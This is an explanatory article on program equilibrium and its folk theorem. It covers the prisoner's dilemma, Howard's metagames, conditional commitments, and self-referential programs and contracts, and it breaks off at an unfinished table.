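# Program equilibrium and its folk theorem

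## The prisoner's dilemma and games played by programs

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program instead of picking an action directly. The programs read one another's text and then pick the actions. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) and argued that players who care only about their own payoffs can cooperate in this way even if they meet only once. The usual prediction is that such players will not cooperate, and the usual example is the prisoner's dilemma.

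### The prisoner's dilemma

Police have arrested two suspects and hold them in separate cells. Each can stay silent or confess. Whatever the other does, a suspect gets off more lightly by confessing, yet both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they replace the prison terms with numbers, where higher is better:

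| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, call these the traditional payoffs. The ordering 5 > 3 > 1 > 0 is enough to create the dilemma, but the exact sizes matter once players randomise.

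If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperating, and Row can choose it without predicting Column's move or knowing his payoffs. The same reasoning holds for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

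A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Nor is either outcome in which only one player cooperates, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation, seem to have seen it as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash replied that this was not evidence against defecting in a single round.

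Players may also randomise. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and the player then cares about the average, or expected, payoff. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, and each draws separately, Row's expected payoff is

3pq + 0 · p(1 − q) + 5(1 − p)q + 1 · (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − p(1 + q).

Row's expected payoff falls as p rises, whatever q is, so Row does best by defecting with certainty. Mixing therefore adds no new equilibrium to this game. But it changes which payoffs the players can reach, and in other games it changes how severely one player can punish another.

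### The minimax value

Suppose Column wants only to keep Row's payoff down, and Row knows this and replies as well as she can. Her best reply is still to defect (p = 0), which gives her 1 + 4q. Column minimizes this by setting q = 0, so Row gets 1. This is her *minimax value*, the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she best responds to them. Tennenholtz calls it the threat point. By symmetry, Column's minimax value is also 1.

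The definition lets the punisher randomise. This makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, but it matters in a game where the punished player wins 1 if two coins show the same side and loses 1 if they differ. If the punisher had to commit to heads or tails, she could match his coin and win 1, but by tossing his coin he holds her to an average of 0. With three or more players, several punishers could randomise separately or coordinate their draws, and Tennenholtz has them randomise separately.

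A pair of payoffs is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least their minimax value, which is 1 for both players in this game. No Nash equilibrium, in this game or any other, gives a player less than their minimax value. If a player here were getting 0.8, they could switch to a best response to the other player's strategy, which by the definition of the minimax value would give them at least 1.

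In the prisoner's dilemma, the harshest punishment is to defect, which a selfish player would do anyway. In many other games, punishing another player lowers the punisher's own payoff.

### Feasible payoffs

A pair of payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it, whether or not they would want to. "Can produce" has two common meanings.

Under *independent mixing* each player randomises separately, as with p and q above. As the two probabilities range from 0 to 1, the pairs of expected payoffs for the game in the table fill the quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (5, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 5).

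The other reading allows a *correlated strategy*, which *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) defines as any probability distribution over the combinations of actions. Suppose both players watch the same coin. On heads Row cooperates and Column defects, and on tails they swap. Each gets 2.5 on average, and the players never both cooperate or both defect. They could not do this by randomising separately, because two players who each cooperate some of the time will sometimes cooperate together. Correlated strategies can achieve every weighted average of the payoffs in the four cells.

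In this prisoner's dilemma the two regions coincide. Players who mix independently can't reproduce the shared coin's pattern of play, but they can match its payoffs. If each cooperates with probability about 0.63, each again averages 2.5. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, however, the regions differ. Swapping roles on a shared coin now gives each player 3.5, while the best equal payoff under independent mixing is about 3.08, reached when each player cooperates with probability 5/6. The upper edge of the independent region curves inwards, below the straight line from (0, 7) to (7, 0) that correlated strategies reach.

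With the original numbers, the payoffs that are both feasible and individually rational fill the part of the four-sided figure where each player gets at least 1. Its corners are (1, 1), (3, 3), and roughly (4.33, 1) and (1, 4.33). The players reach (4.33, 1) when Column always cooperates and Row cooperates a third of the time. Column then gets no more than from mutual defection, but the theorems that follow apply to this point just as they do to (3, 3).

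### What repetition adds

Many more outcomes can be equilibria when the same players play a game repeatedly. The *folk theorem* for repeated games is, roughly, that if the players are patient enough, every feasible and individually rational payoff is the average payoff of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. It got its name because game theorists widely knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Robert Aumann (2005) summed up the idea in his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, by comparing repetition to an enforcement mechanism.

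Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". A player who defects first gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round counts δ times as much as the one before it, where δ lies between 0 and 1, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when δ is ½ or more. Sufficiently patient players therefore keep cooperating out of self-interest.

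Cooperation in the repeated game depends on future rounds, because the threat of later punishment deters players from defecting now. If the players know which round is last, this deterrent fails. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so rational players defect there. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people mostly don't behave this way until the final few rounds.

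Punishment can also hurt the punisher. In an example of Aumann's, Rowena can split money evenly with Colin, 10 each, or take 100 and leave him 1. Colin can punish her only with a move that leaves them both with nothing. If he threatens to use it forever after a single greedy split, Rowena does best to stay fair, as long as a dollar next year is worth at least 90 cents to her today. But Colin might not carry out the threat, since he would be giving up 1 every year after it had already failed to deter her. A stricter version of the folk theorem addresses this problem by requiring that the punishment itself be an equilibrium after any history of play (Sorin 2023). Aumann and Lloyd Shapley proved this version, and Ariel Rubinstein did so independently. In Aumann's sketch of the proof, Colin punishes Rowena only until her greedy split is no longer profitable, and if he fails to punish her, she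 punishes him.

Repetition also lets players take turns, which they cannot do if they meet only once. If Row alone defects on odd days and Column alone defects on even days, their average payoffs over time match those of the shared coin. For this reason, textbook versions of the theorem usually count every weighted average of the outcomes as feasible, as *ECON 6110, Microeconomic Theory III Section 8* (Xu, 2025) does.

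### Programs in place of actions

Repeated play allows players to reach the better outcome, but players who meet only once need another way to reach it. Aumann observes that they can simply agree on it where courts enforce agreements. Tennenholtz proposes a way that works in a single round without a court.

Start from an ordinary one-shot game, the *base game*; here it is the prisoner's dilemma. In the *program game* built on it, each of the two players submits a program. Player 1's program receives the text of player 2's program as input, and player 2's program receives the text of player 1's. Each program outputs an action or a mixed strategy. The players' outputs then take effect together in the base game, and the base game's table fixes the payoffs. If P₁ and P₂ are the two programs and u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game, then in the program game player 1 gets

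U₁(P₁, P₂) = u₁(P₁(P₂), P₂(P₁)),

where P₁(P₂) stands for whatever P₁ outputs after reading the text of P₂. The formula assumes that both programs eventually stop and give an answer, which takes some care to guarantee.

A *program equilibrium* is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which no player gains by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. The game is possible because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz traces this idea to John von Neumann's 1945 draft on the design of an early computer.

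In the base game, holding the other player's choice fixed means holding an action fixed, so a defector still faces cooperation and gets 5. In the program game, it means holding a program fixed, and that program's output can change with its input. If player 1 switches programs, player 2's program reads the new text and may produce a different action, so player 1's deviation can be punished within the single round.

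Whether reading the opponent's program makes cooperation an equilibrium depends on what the programs check for. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome, since two programs can ignore their input and always defect, and no program can earn more than 1 against an unconditional defector. A program could instead cooperate if the other program's text has an even number of characters and defect otherwise. If its own text has an even number, two copies cooperate and earn 3 each, but they do not form an equilibrium, because a defector can easily pass the test. Either player can collect 5 by submitting a program that always defects, padded with a space if necessary to make its character count even.

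A program's condition for cooperating must be one that no profitable deviation can satisfy. The simplest such condition is that the other program's text is identical to its own. Tennenholtz used this condition to obtain mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and his general theorem extends the method to every individually rational payoff that the players can reach by mixing independently.

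The set-up is older than its name. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace it to Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998. They see it as a model of interactions between AI agents whose code is open to inspection, and also of smart contracts and human institutions that work in public. Until recently, the work was almost all theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who use the name "open-source game", have had language models write Python programs that read each other and then play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

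Tennenholtz saw his programs as giving a precise meaning to the instruction "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". Read literally, that sentence makes one player's action depend on the other's action, while the programs above depend only on a text. This difference determines whether the instruction makes sense when both players adopt it.

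## Conditioning on the other player's action: metagames

If Column moves second, he can follow the plan "I will cooperate if you will cooperate" by copying Row's action. When both players move at once, neither can see the other's action first, and if both adopt the plan, each player's action depends on the other's. The two plans are then like simultaneous equations, which may have one solution, several or none.

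*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of two conditional commitments that cannot both be kept. Two shops each advertise a product at $500 and add that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. Either shop could keep its promise if its rival's price were fixed. If the rival charged $480, for example, the shop would charge $430. But if the two shops charge p and q, the advertisements require p = q − 50 and q = p − 50, and therefore p = p − 100, which is impossible.

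The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma. A player whose promise depends only on the other's action has four possible promises: always cooperate, always defect, match the other's action, or do the opposite ("mismatch"). The table lists the outcomes that fit each pair of promises. Row's action comes first, and C and D stand for cooperate and defect.

| Row's promise | Column: always C | Column: match | Column: mismatch | Column: always D |
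|---|---|---|---|---|
| **always C** | CC | CC | CD | CD |
| **match** | CC | CC or DD | none | DD |
| **mismatch** | DC | none | CD or DC | CD |
| **always D** | DC | DD | DC | DD |

In twelve of the sixteen pairs, at least one player ignores the other, and exactly one outcome fits. Problems arise in the middle four cells, where each player's action depends on the other's. If both players match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their promises, and the promises don't determine which will happen. This is unfortunate because two matchers are the pair one would want for getting cooperation in a single round. If Row matches and Column mismatches, no outcome fits. If Row cooperates, Column must defect, so Row must defect, so Column must cooperate, so Row must cooperate, and the cycle repeats.

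### Howard's levels

Nigel Howard's solution, in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), was to build the promises in levels, so that a rule responds only to choices from the level below it. He called the enlarged game a metagame and defined it, as quoted in Marinoff's *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, as the game that would exist if one player chose his strategy knowing the strategies of the others. The step can be repeated, with another player choosing his strategy knowing the choices made in the first metagame.

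With one level of conditioning, Row picks an action, C or D, and Column picks one of the four promises above, called his policies from here on. Every combination now has exactly one outcome, because Row's action doesn't depend on anything. But the players are no better off, because mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. "Always D" is a best choice for Column whichever action Row takes, and Row's best reply to it is to defect. If Row expected Column to match her action, she would cooperate, but then Column would get 5 instead of 3 by switching to "always D".

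At the next level, Row picks a rule instead of an action. The rule gives her action in response to each of Column's four policies, and since there are two possible actions for each policy, she has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. We can write each rule as four letters, which are her responses to "always C", "match", "mismatch" and "always D", in that order. Under dcdd, for instance, she cooperates if Column's policy is "match" and defects otherwise. Row's rule applied to Column's policy determines her action, and Column's policy applied to that action determines his action.

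The full game has 64 cells, but the payoffs in each depend only on Column's policy and on the one letter with which Row's rule answers it. So a much smaller table will do (Row's payoff comes first):

| Column's policy | Row answers c | Row answers d |
|---|---|---|
| **always C** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **match** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **mismatch** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
| **always D** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

In an equilibrium, Row must choose the better of her two responses to Column's policy, which leaves four cases to check.

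- Column uses "always C". Row's better answer is d, which leaves Column with 0. He can get at least 1 by switching to "always D", so this is not an equilibrium.
- Column uses "mismatch". Row's better answer is again d and Column again gets 0, so he switches here too.
- Column uses "match". Row's better answer is c, and both get 3. Column must not gain by switching. "Always C" never pays him more than 3, so Row's first letter can be either c or d. "Mismatch" and "always D" would each pay him 5 if Row answered c, so her third and fourth letters must both be d. Two rules qualify: ccdd and dcdd.
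- Column uses "always D". Row's better answer is d, and both get 1. Each of Column's other policies would pay him 3 or 5 if Row answered it with c, so she must answer d to all of them. One rule qualifies: dddd.

So the game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises. In two of them, "match" against ccdd and "match" against dcdd, both players cooperate. In the third, "always D" against dddd, both defect.

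The rule dcdd also gives Row the better of her two possible payoffs against every policy Column could choose, so she can adopt it without predicting his choice. It is weakly dominant by the usual definition, because no other rule ever does better and each of the others does worse against at least one policy. (Marinoff denies this, and coins the term "set-theoretic dominance" for getting the better payoff against every policy.) If Column expects dcdd, his four policies are worth 0, 3, 0 and 1 to him, in the order of the table, so he chooses to match, also out of self-interest.

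Column has to predict Row correctly, though. If he thought all sixteen rules equally likely, he would expect her to answer any policy with c half the time. "Always D" would then give him an average payoff of 3, and "match" only 2. The mutual-defection equilibrium also survives, even though dddd is a slightly foolish rule for Row. She would do better to answer "match" with c, but this doesn't affect her payoff as long as Column never matches.

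### What the metagame was supposed to solve

The game theorist Anatol Rapoport took up the result enthusiastically. According to Marinoff, he observed that this second-level metagame reconciles individual and collective rationality, because the choice that is best for each player is also good for the pair. *Escape From Paradox*, Rapoport's 1967 article for *Scientific American*, presented the dilemma as a case where broadening the logical framework of a problem can solve it. According to J. V. Howard (1988; a different Howard), Rapoport had earlier put forward, without pressing it, an argument that two players who reason alike will choose alike, and he later supported the metagame as the resolution.

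The obvious objection is that the metagame is a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The suspects in their cells can't see each other's policies or actions, so confessing still dominates silence for them, even if players would cooperate in the 16-by-4 metagame. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, held that metagame theory does not solve the paradox that both players do better if both play irrationally.

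A year later, in the same journal, Nigel Howard's *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976) called his solution descriptive, not normative. He said the solution was to show that cooperation is an equilibrium of the full metagame, so he was not advising a prisoner to stay silent. This answers part of the objection, but the metagame describes a situation accurately only if something in it lets the players' choices respond to each other as the rules specify.

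Row can write down the rule dcdd without knowing Column's policy, just as a chess strategy specifies replies to moves that nobody has made yet. But a chess player sees each move before replying to it. Unless someone takes Row's rule and Column's policy, works out the two actions and makes the players stick to them, Row must still choose between C and D without knowing what Column will do.

Marinoff makes a similar point about persuasion: if the metagame argument convinces one prisoner to cooperate, it may equally well convince the other to exploit her. He suggests, but did not run, an experiment in which 300 randomly matched pairs play by anonymous ballot, some after a lecture on the dilemma alone and others after one that also covers the metagame. Even if the second lecture made people cooperate more, the ballots would be independent of one another, and anyone who defected against a cooperator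 would still get the higher payoff.

Salcedo (2012), in *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments*, complains that Howard and Rapoport are not very explicit about why the players' choices depend on each other, and he works out how much dependence is possible when nobody can commit. In his example, adapted from work by Nishihara, the two suspects share a lawyer, who schedules their meetings with the prosecutor in random order. He advises each to stay silent unless the other has already confessed, and tells them nothing else. A suspect advised to stay silent therefore doesn't know whether she is first or second. If she confesses and is first, her partner will hear of it and confess too, so she gets 1. If she confesses and is second, her partner has already stayed silent, so she gets 5. The two cases are equally likely, so confessing gives her 3 on average, the same as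 staying silent.

With the payoffs used here, cooperation only just holds. It fails if the lone defector's payoff rises above 5. At 7, for example, confessing is worth 4 on average. In any game, a player can be punished within the round only if the other moves later, and they can't both move later. Fully deterring both players would require each to be able to respond to the other, so Salcedo's players reach more outcomes than players who choose independently, but he gets no folk theorem.

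### Conditioning on actions directly

Howard's levels avoid circularity, but they treat the players differently, and the number of rules grows very quickly with each level. If Column were now to respond to each of Row's sixteen rules, he would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 options. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why the model found few applications.

Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, return to the simple promises, let both players make them, and add rules for when the promises don't settle the outcome. If exactly one outcome fits everyone's promises, the players get it. If several fit, they get the one that is at least as good for every player as all the others, if there is one. Anything else is a "disagreement", and in the basic version everyone then receives the worst payoff in the game. The players might submit their promises to a computer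 or a trusted third party, which would apply these rules.

Under these conventions, two matchers get 3 each, since both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A matcher and a mismatcher get 0 each. Two mismatchers also get 0 each, because Column prefers CD and Row prefers DC. Against a matcher, a player now gets 3 by matching or always cooperating, 1 by always defecting and 0 by mismatching. Two matchers are therefore in equilibrium. The only other equilibrium among the sixteen pairs in the first table above is two players who always defect.

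Bastianello and Ismail prove a two-player folk theorem of this kind. An outcome of the base game can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when it gives each player at least their *maximin* payoff, the most a player can guarantee by sticking to a single action. To support such an outcome, each player promises, "If you do your part, I will do mine, and if you do anything else, I will do whatever hurts you most given what you did." To support mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, each player promises to match the other's action.

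This result differs from the folk theorem for repeated games in two ways. It covers only single cells of the payoff table, not mixtures of them, and the punishment can push a player below her minimax value. In the coin-matching game, Column can hold Row to her minimax value of 0 by tossing his coin. If he can condition on her action, he can promise to show the opposite of whatever she shows, and then she loses 1 for certain. Tossing her coin doesn't help, because he responds to the side that comes up. If Column wins whatever Row loses, this outcome is an equilibrium in the model, since Row's maximin payoff is −1.

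Bastianello and Ismail point out that with four or more players, the stipulated penalty can make *every* outcome of the base game an equilibrium outcome, including ones that leave a player with less than she could guarantee herself in the base game. The players can arrange their promises so that if any one of them deviates, the promises contradict one another and everyone gets the worst payoff. This happens even if the deviator promises nothing and just picks a safe action, because the others' promises are then inconsistent among themselves. Bastianello and Ismail therefore look for equilibria in which no group of players can gain by deviating together, but these do not always exist.

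They also consider a gentler convention for cases where no outcome fits every player's promise. Each player then gets their average payoff over the outcomes that fit at least one promise. When a matcher faces a mismatcher, all four cells count, and each player gets (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. This is less than 3, so two matchers are still in equilibrium. But if the lone defector's payoff were 9, the average would be 3.25, and a player facing a matcher would do better to create a contradiction on purpose. Whether cooperation is stable therefore depends on which payoffs the convention assigns to contradictory promises, and nothing in the promises favors one convention over another.

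### Conditioning on the promise itself

Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity. In their model of commitment devices, a player's device responds to the device the other player chose, never to the action that device produces. For the shops, this means each advertisement must set a price for every possible advertisement by the competitor. Suppose each shop posts a price of $500 and promises to charge $50 less than the other's *posted* price. Both then charge $450. This isn't circular, because the posted prices are fixed before anyone works out a selling price.

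Each shop promised to undercut the other, but neither ends up cheaper. Similarly, Row cares whether Column will cooperate, but with a rule that responds to Column's device, Row has to judge this from the device alone.

Tennenholtz's programs follow the same principle, with the program's text in place of the advertisement. In Howard's metagame, Row's rule responds to Column's policy, but Column's policy can respond only to Row's action. In the program game, both players respond on equal terms, without a hierarchy of levels. Circularity can still return if each program runs the other to predict its action, since the two may then never halt. A program that only compares texts avoids this, but it needs a way to refer to its own text to check whether the other program's text is the same.

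## How a program can refer to its own text

Tennenholtz's test for identical texts relies on both roles that von Neumann saw in a program. The computer compares the two programs as files, character by character, and the comparison is also an instruction that the computer carries out. Tennenholtz remarks that this double role is obvious to any programmer today, who can easily write a program that reads and prints its own file.

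In Tennenholtz's two-player program, the test is "IF P1 = P2", where P1 and P2 stand for the texts of player 1's and player 2's programs. The computer holds both files, so neither program has to identify its own text. For games with more players, he uses the keyword MY PROGRAM, for which the computer supplies the text of the program it appears in. A program can then test whether, say, player 3's text differs from its own.

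In the program game as defined earlier, however, a program receives only the other player's text. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, likewise gives each player a full description of the opponent but not of himself, because he finds the second less natural to assume. A program can still work out its own text, so the keyword MY PROGRAM is only a convenience. If cooperation required it, a sceptic could object that Tennenholtz's result depended on a special feature of the programming language.

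### Rebuilding the text from a part of it

A program cannot contain a complete copy of its own text in quotation marks to compare with the other player's text. As Rubinstein notes, the whole program is always longer than any text inside it, and adding the missing characters to the copy makes the program longer too.

The solution is to store only part of the text and compute the rest. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The following is a clique program, one that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, built in this way:

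```
data = "mine = 'data = ' + quote(data) + newline + data; if other = mine then cooperate else defect"
mine = 'data = ' + quote(data) + newline + data; if other = mine then cooperate else defect
```

The program has two lines. Its input, `other`, is the text of the other player's program. A plus sign joins texts end to end, `quote` puts double quotation marks around a text, and `newline` is a line break. The first line gives the name `data` to everything between the double quotation marks, which is an exact copy of the second line. The second line then assembles a text called `mine` from four pieces:

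| Piece | What it adds to `mine` |
|---|---|
| `'data = '` | the first few characters of line 1 |
| `quote(data)` | the rest of line 1, which is the stored text in double quotation marks |
| `newline` | the break between the lines |
| `data` | line 2, which is the stored text without the quotation marks |

`mine` is now the text of the whole program. If the other player has submitted a copy, `other` and `mine` match, and the program cooperates. If the other program is just the word `defect`, the texts differ and the program defects. It also defects against a copy with one extra space. Since it never runs the other program, it always finishes.

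Line 1 stores only the text of line 2, so it doesn't have to contain itself. Line 2 stays short because it refers to the stored text by the name `data` instead of including it. The same string appears in both of von Neumann's roles, as a file in line 1 and as instructions in line 2.

J. V. Howard published a program of this kind in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), sixteen years before Tennenholtz's paper. The program checks the other program's text piece by piece instead of first assembling its own. Howard's English version, which he gives before the code, consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. It tests whether the other text has exactly this form and wording.

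His version in BASIC, a simple programming language, has 37 numbered lines: 18 instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat those instructions, and a line that marks the end. The program goes through its data twice, comparing it first with the other program's instructions and then with the other program's data. It works out the line numbers by counting in tens. If every line matches, it prints "Same Program", and at the first mismatch it prints "Different Program" and stops.

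The method also works for tasks other than testing for a copy. In the two-line program, we could replace the instruction "if other = mine then cooperate else defect" with any other computation on `mine` and `other`. As long as we make the same change in the stored text, the new program also reconstructs its own text correctly. This is the idea behind Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938. For every computable procedure F that takes two texts, there is a program p such that, for every input y,

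p(y) = F(p, y).

On the left, p receives only y, while on the right, F also receives the text of p. So any program that a player could write with MY PROGRAM has an equivalent without it. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) lets programs read their own source code but points out that none of his results depend on this assumption. Mikio Nakayama uses a recursion theorem to loosen J. V. Howard's test. He proves that "kinship-recognizing" programs exist, which recognize similar programs as well as exact copies.

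Logicians have a matching result for formulas of arithmetic, the *diagonal lemma*. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call both techniques "quining" in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. The version for formulas represents texts as numbers, and economists have used it to write contracts that refer to themselves.

### Contracts that refer to themselves by number

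Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, introduce the problem with a tax rule. Pennsylvania exempts people who work there but live in another state from tax, provided the other state has a "reciprocal" agreement. If the other state exempted Pennsylvanians unconditionally, Pennsylvania could tax that state's residents without losing anything, so the other state needs a conditional law like Pennsylvania's. A reciprocal contract is therefore defined in terms of itself, as one that grants the exemption if the other state offers a reciprocal contract and refuses it otherwise.

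Peters and Szentes fix a formal language that includes arithmetic, let the players write any contract in it, and show that one of these is the reciprocal contract, under which two states that sign it exempt each other. They object to adding this contract to the list of contracts that states may sign and stipulating its effect, because that chooses the available contracts to fit the desired outcome, and more complicated games would need more and more special terms.

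A contract in this language takes a number as input and returns an action. A *Gödel code* is a whole number that stands for a text, and different texts have different codes. The notation [c] means the code of contract c. If the players sign c₁ and c₂, player 1 takes the action c₁([c₂]) and player 2 takes the action c₂([c₁]). Every pair of contracts therefore has exactly one outcome.

A contract meant to cooperate only with copies of itself might state its own code directly: "Cooperate if the other contract's code is n, and otherwise defect." Here n must be the code of the contract that contains it, and there is usually no such number. Suppose the coding replaces each character with a number from 10 to 99 and joins the results. If n has 50 digits, writing it in the contract takes 50 characters, which add 100 digits to the contract's code, so the code is longer than n and can't equal it. The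 same is true whatever the length of n. A program can't quote itself in full for the same reason.

Peters and Szentes solve this by starting with an incomplete contract, in which a free variable x marks the blanks:

"Cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text you get by filling the blanks in text number x with the number x. Otherwise defect."

In symbols, let ⟨x⟩ be the text whose code is x, and let ⟨x⟩(x) be that text with the number x in its blanks. Then the incomplete contract is

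cₓ(n) = C if n = [⟨x⟩(x)], and D otherwise.

The incomplete contract is itself a text, so it has a code. Suppose this code is 52 (real codes are much longer). Filling the blanks with 52 gives a complete contract:

"Cooperate if the other contract's code is the code of the text you get by filling the blanks in text number 52 with the number 52. Otherwise defect."

To apply this contract, we look up text number 52, the incomplete contract, and fill its blanks with 52. The result is the complete contract we are applying. If the complete contract's code is 907, it prescribes cooperation exactly when the other contract's code is also 907. The contract doesn't contain the number 907, only 52 and a method for getting from 52 to 907. In the two-line program, the stored text serves the same purpose as the number 52.

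Peters and Szentes also state the problem in general form. Let cₙ be the contract that cooperates when the other contract's code is g(n), for some rule g. The contract refers to itself if [cₙ] = g(n). With g(n) = n, this equation usually has no solution. With g(n) = [⟨n⟩(n)], the code of the incomplete contract is always a solution.

Without self-reference, a state's law could contain only a finite number of nested conditions. Suppose law 0 exempts every state, law 1 exempts only states with law 0, law 2 exempts only states with law 1, and so on. Two states with law 2 do not exempt each other, because each requires the other to have law 1. If one state has law 3 and the other has law 2, only the first exempts the other. For two states to exempt each other, at least one must have law 0, and its partner can then withdraw its own exemption and still be exempt. Peters and Szentes see the endless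 version of this sequence ("exempt any state that exempts any state that exempts...") as the essence of reciprocity, and the self-referring contract expresses it in a finite text.

### Contracts that refer to one another

Often the parties to an agreement have different things to do. In another example from Peters and Szentes, state A should grant a full exemption and state B a partial one. Contract A must then refer to contract B, and B to A. The same method works with two incomplete contracts, each with blanks marked x and y:

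- **Incomplete A:** "Exempt fully if the other contract is the text you get by filling the blanks in text number y with x and y. Otherwise do not exempt."
- **Incomplete B:** "Exempt partly if the other contract is the text you get by filling the blanks in text number x with x and y. Otherwise do not exempt."

Suppose incomplete A has code 60 and incomplete B has code 75. In both texts, we replace x with 60 and y with 75. Contract A then requires the other contract to be the text with code 75 after x and y are replaced by 60 and 75, which is the finished contract B. Contract B requires the other contract to be the text with code 60 after the same replacements, which is the finished contract A. For more players, we use one incomplete contract and one letter per player, so each finished contract can refer to all the others.

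Programs can refer to one another in the same way. J. V. Howard notes that his algorithm can easily be turned into two programs, P and Q, each of which recognizes the other but not itself. Rubinstein leaves a similar pair as an exercise. Tennenholtz has all players submit the same text, even in games where they have different roles, so he doesn't need cross-reference. A second keyword, MY INDEX, stands for the number of the player who submitted the program.

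### Who used self-recognition to get cooperation

J. V. Howard took as a model Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma against each other repeatedly and had access only to each other's moves. One entry, by J. Graaskamp, tried to recognize a copy of itself from the first 56 moves. In a single round, a program has no earlier moves to go by, so it has to recognize a copy of itself by reading the opponent's text.

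Preston McAfee had this idea by 1984. Just before his own paper went to print, J. V. Howard learned that McAfee had independently reached the same result and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, McAfee's solution was also the clique program, but he wrote it as a formula in recursion theory, while Howard used BASIC.

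J. V. Howard was interested in the argument that two players who reason alike will choose alike, but he wanted to avoid its assumptions about rationality and free will, so he replaced the people with programs. In his imaginary tournament, each program reads its opponent's text and plays every other program once. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3. Suppose five copies of the clique program, which he calls MIRROR, play alongside five unconditional defectors. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of its four games against other copies and 1 from each of its five games against defectors, so it scores 13 in total, while each defector scores 9.

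He also considered programs that predict their opponents. A program on a fast computer could calculate what a program on a slow computer will do and then make the same move, so the slow program would do best to cooperate. If the slow programs cooperate with the fast type and with their own copies, but not with other slow types, the fast program earns the most.

J. V. Howard argues that if programs could instead run for any finite time, for every program there would be another that could forecast its moves, but no single program could forecast all the others.

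The philosopher Peter Danielson also had programs play such games, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), to ask whether it can be rational to act morally. Tennenholtz cites both him and Nigel Howard, who devised the metagames, for discussing conditional moves in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Who used computable players to study rational play

J. V. Howard took the idea of players who recognize each other's type from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. LaVictoire and colleagues quote a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* (Binmore, 1987) in which he suggests that players modelled as Turing machines (a standard mathematical model of a computer) could exchange Gödel numbers before a game. He insists that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently, and should have "the capacity to exploit bad play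 by the opponents". But LaVictoire and colleagues report that his analysis rejects cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Binmore knew of McAfee's manuscript, which is in his list of references. The second part of his paper (Binmore, 1988) explores what modelling rational players as computing machines involves.

Rubinstein says that many of the ideas in his chapter on computable players had appeared in Binmore's 1987 paper and in a 1990 paper by Luca Anderlini. David Canning worked on the same subject in a 1988 discussion paper on rationality when players are Turing machines and in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (1992).

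Rubinstein asks whether there is a machine that always chooses a best response to its opponent's action, whatever machine the opponent uses. A machine may run forever or give a meaningless answer, so he gives each player a *default action* for such cases. Whether such a machine exists depends on the game and the default actions.

A suitable machine does exist for a game where both players want to match each other's action and have the same default. It reads the opponent's machine, calculates what that machine does against it, and makes the same choice. If the calculation never ends, neither machine answers, and the matching defaults are again best responses. The machine needs its own text for this calculation, and Rubinstein provides it through self-recognition, in which the machine goes through a list of all possible machines until it recognizes itself.

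In the following game, with b as both players' default, no such machine exists for Row:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
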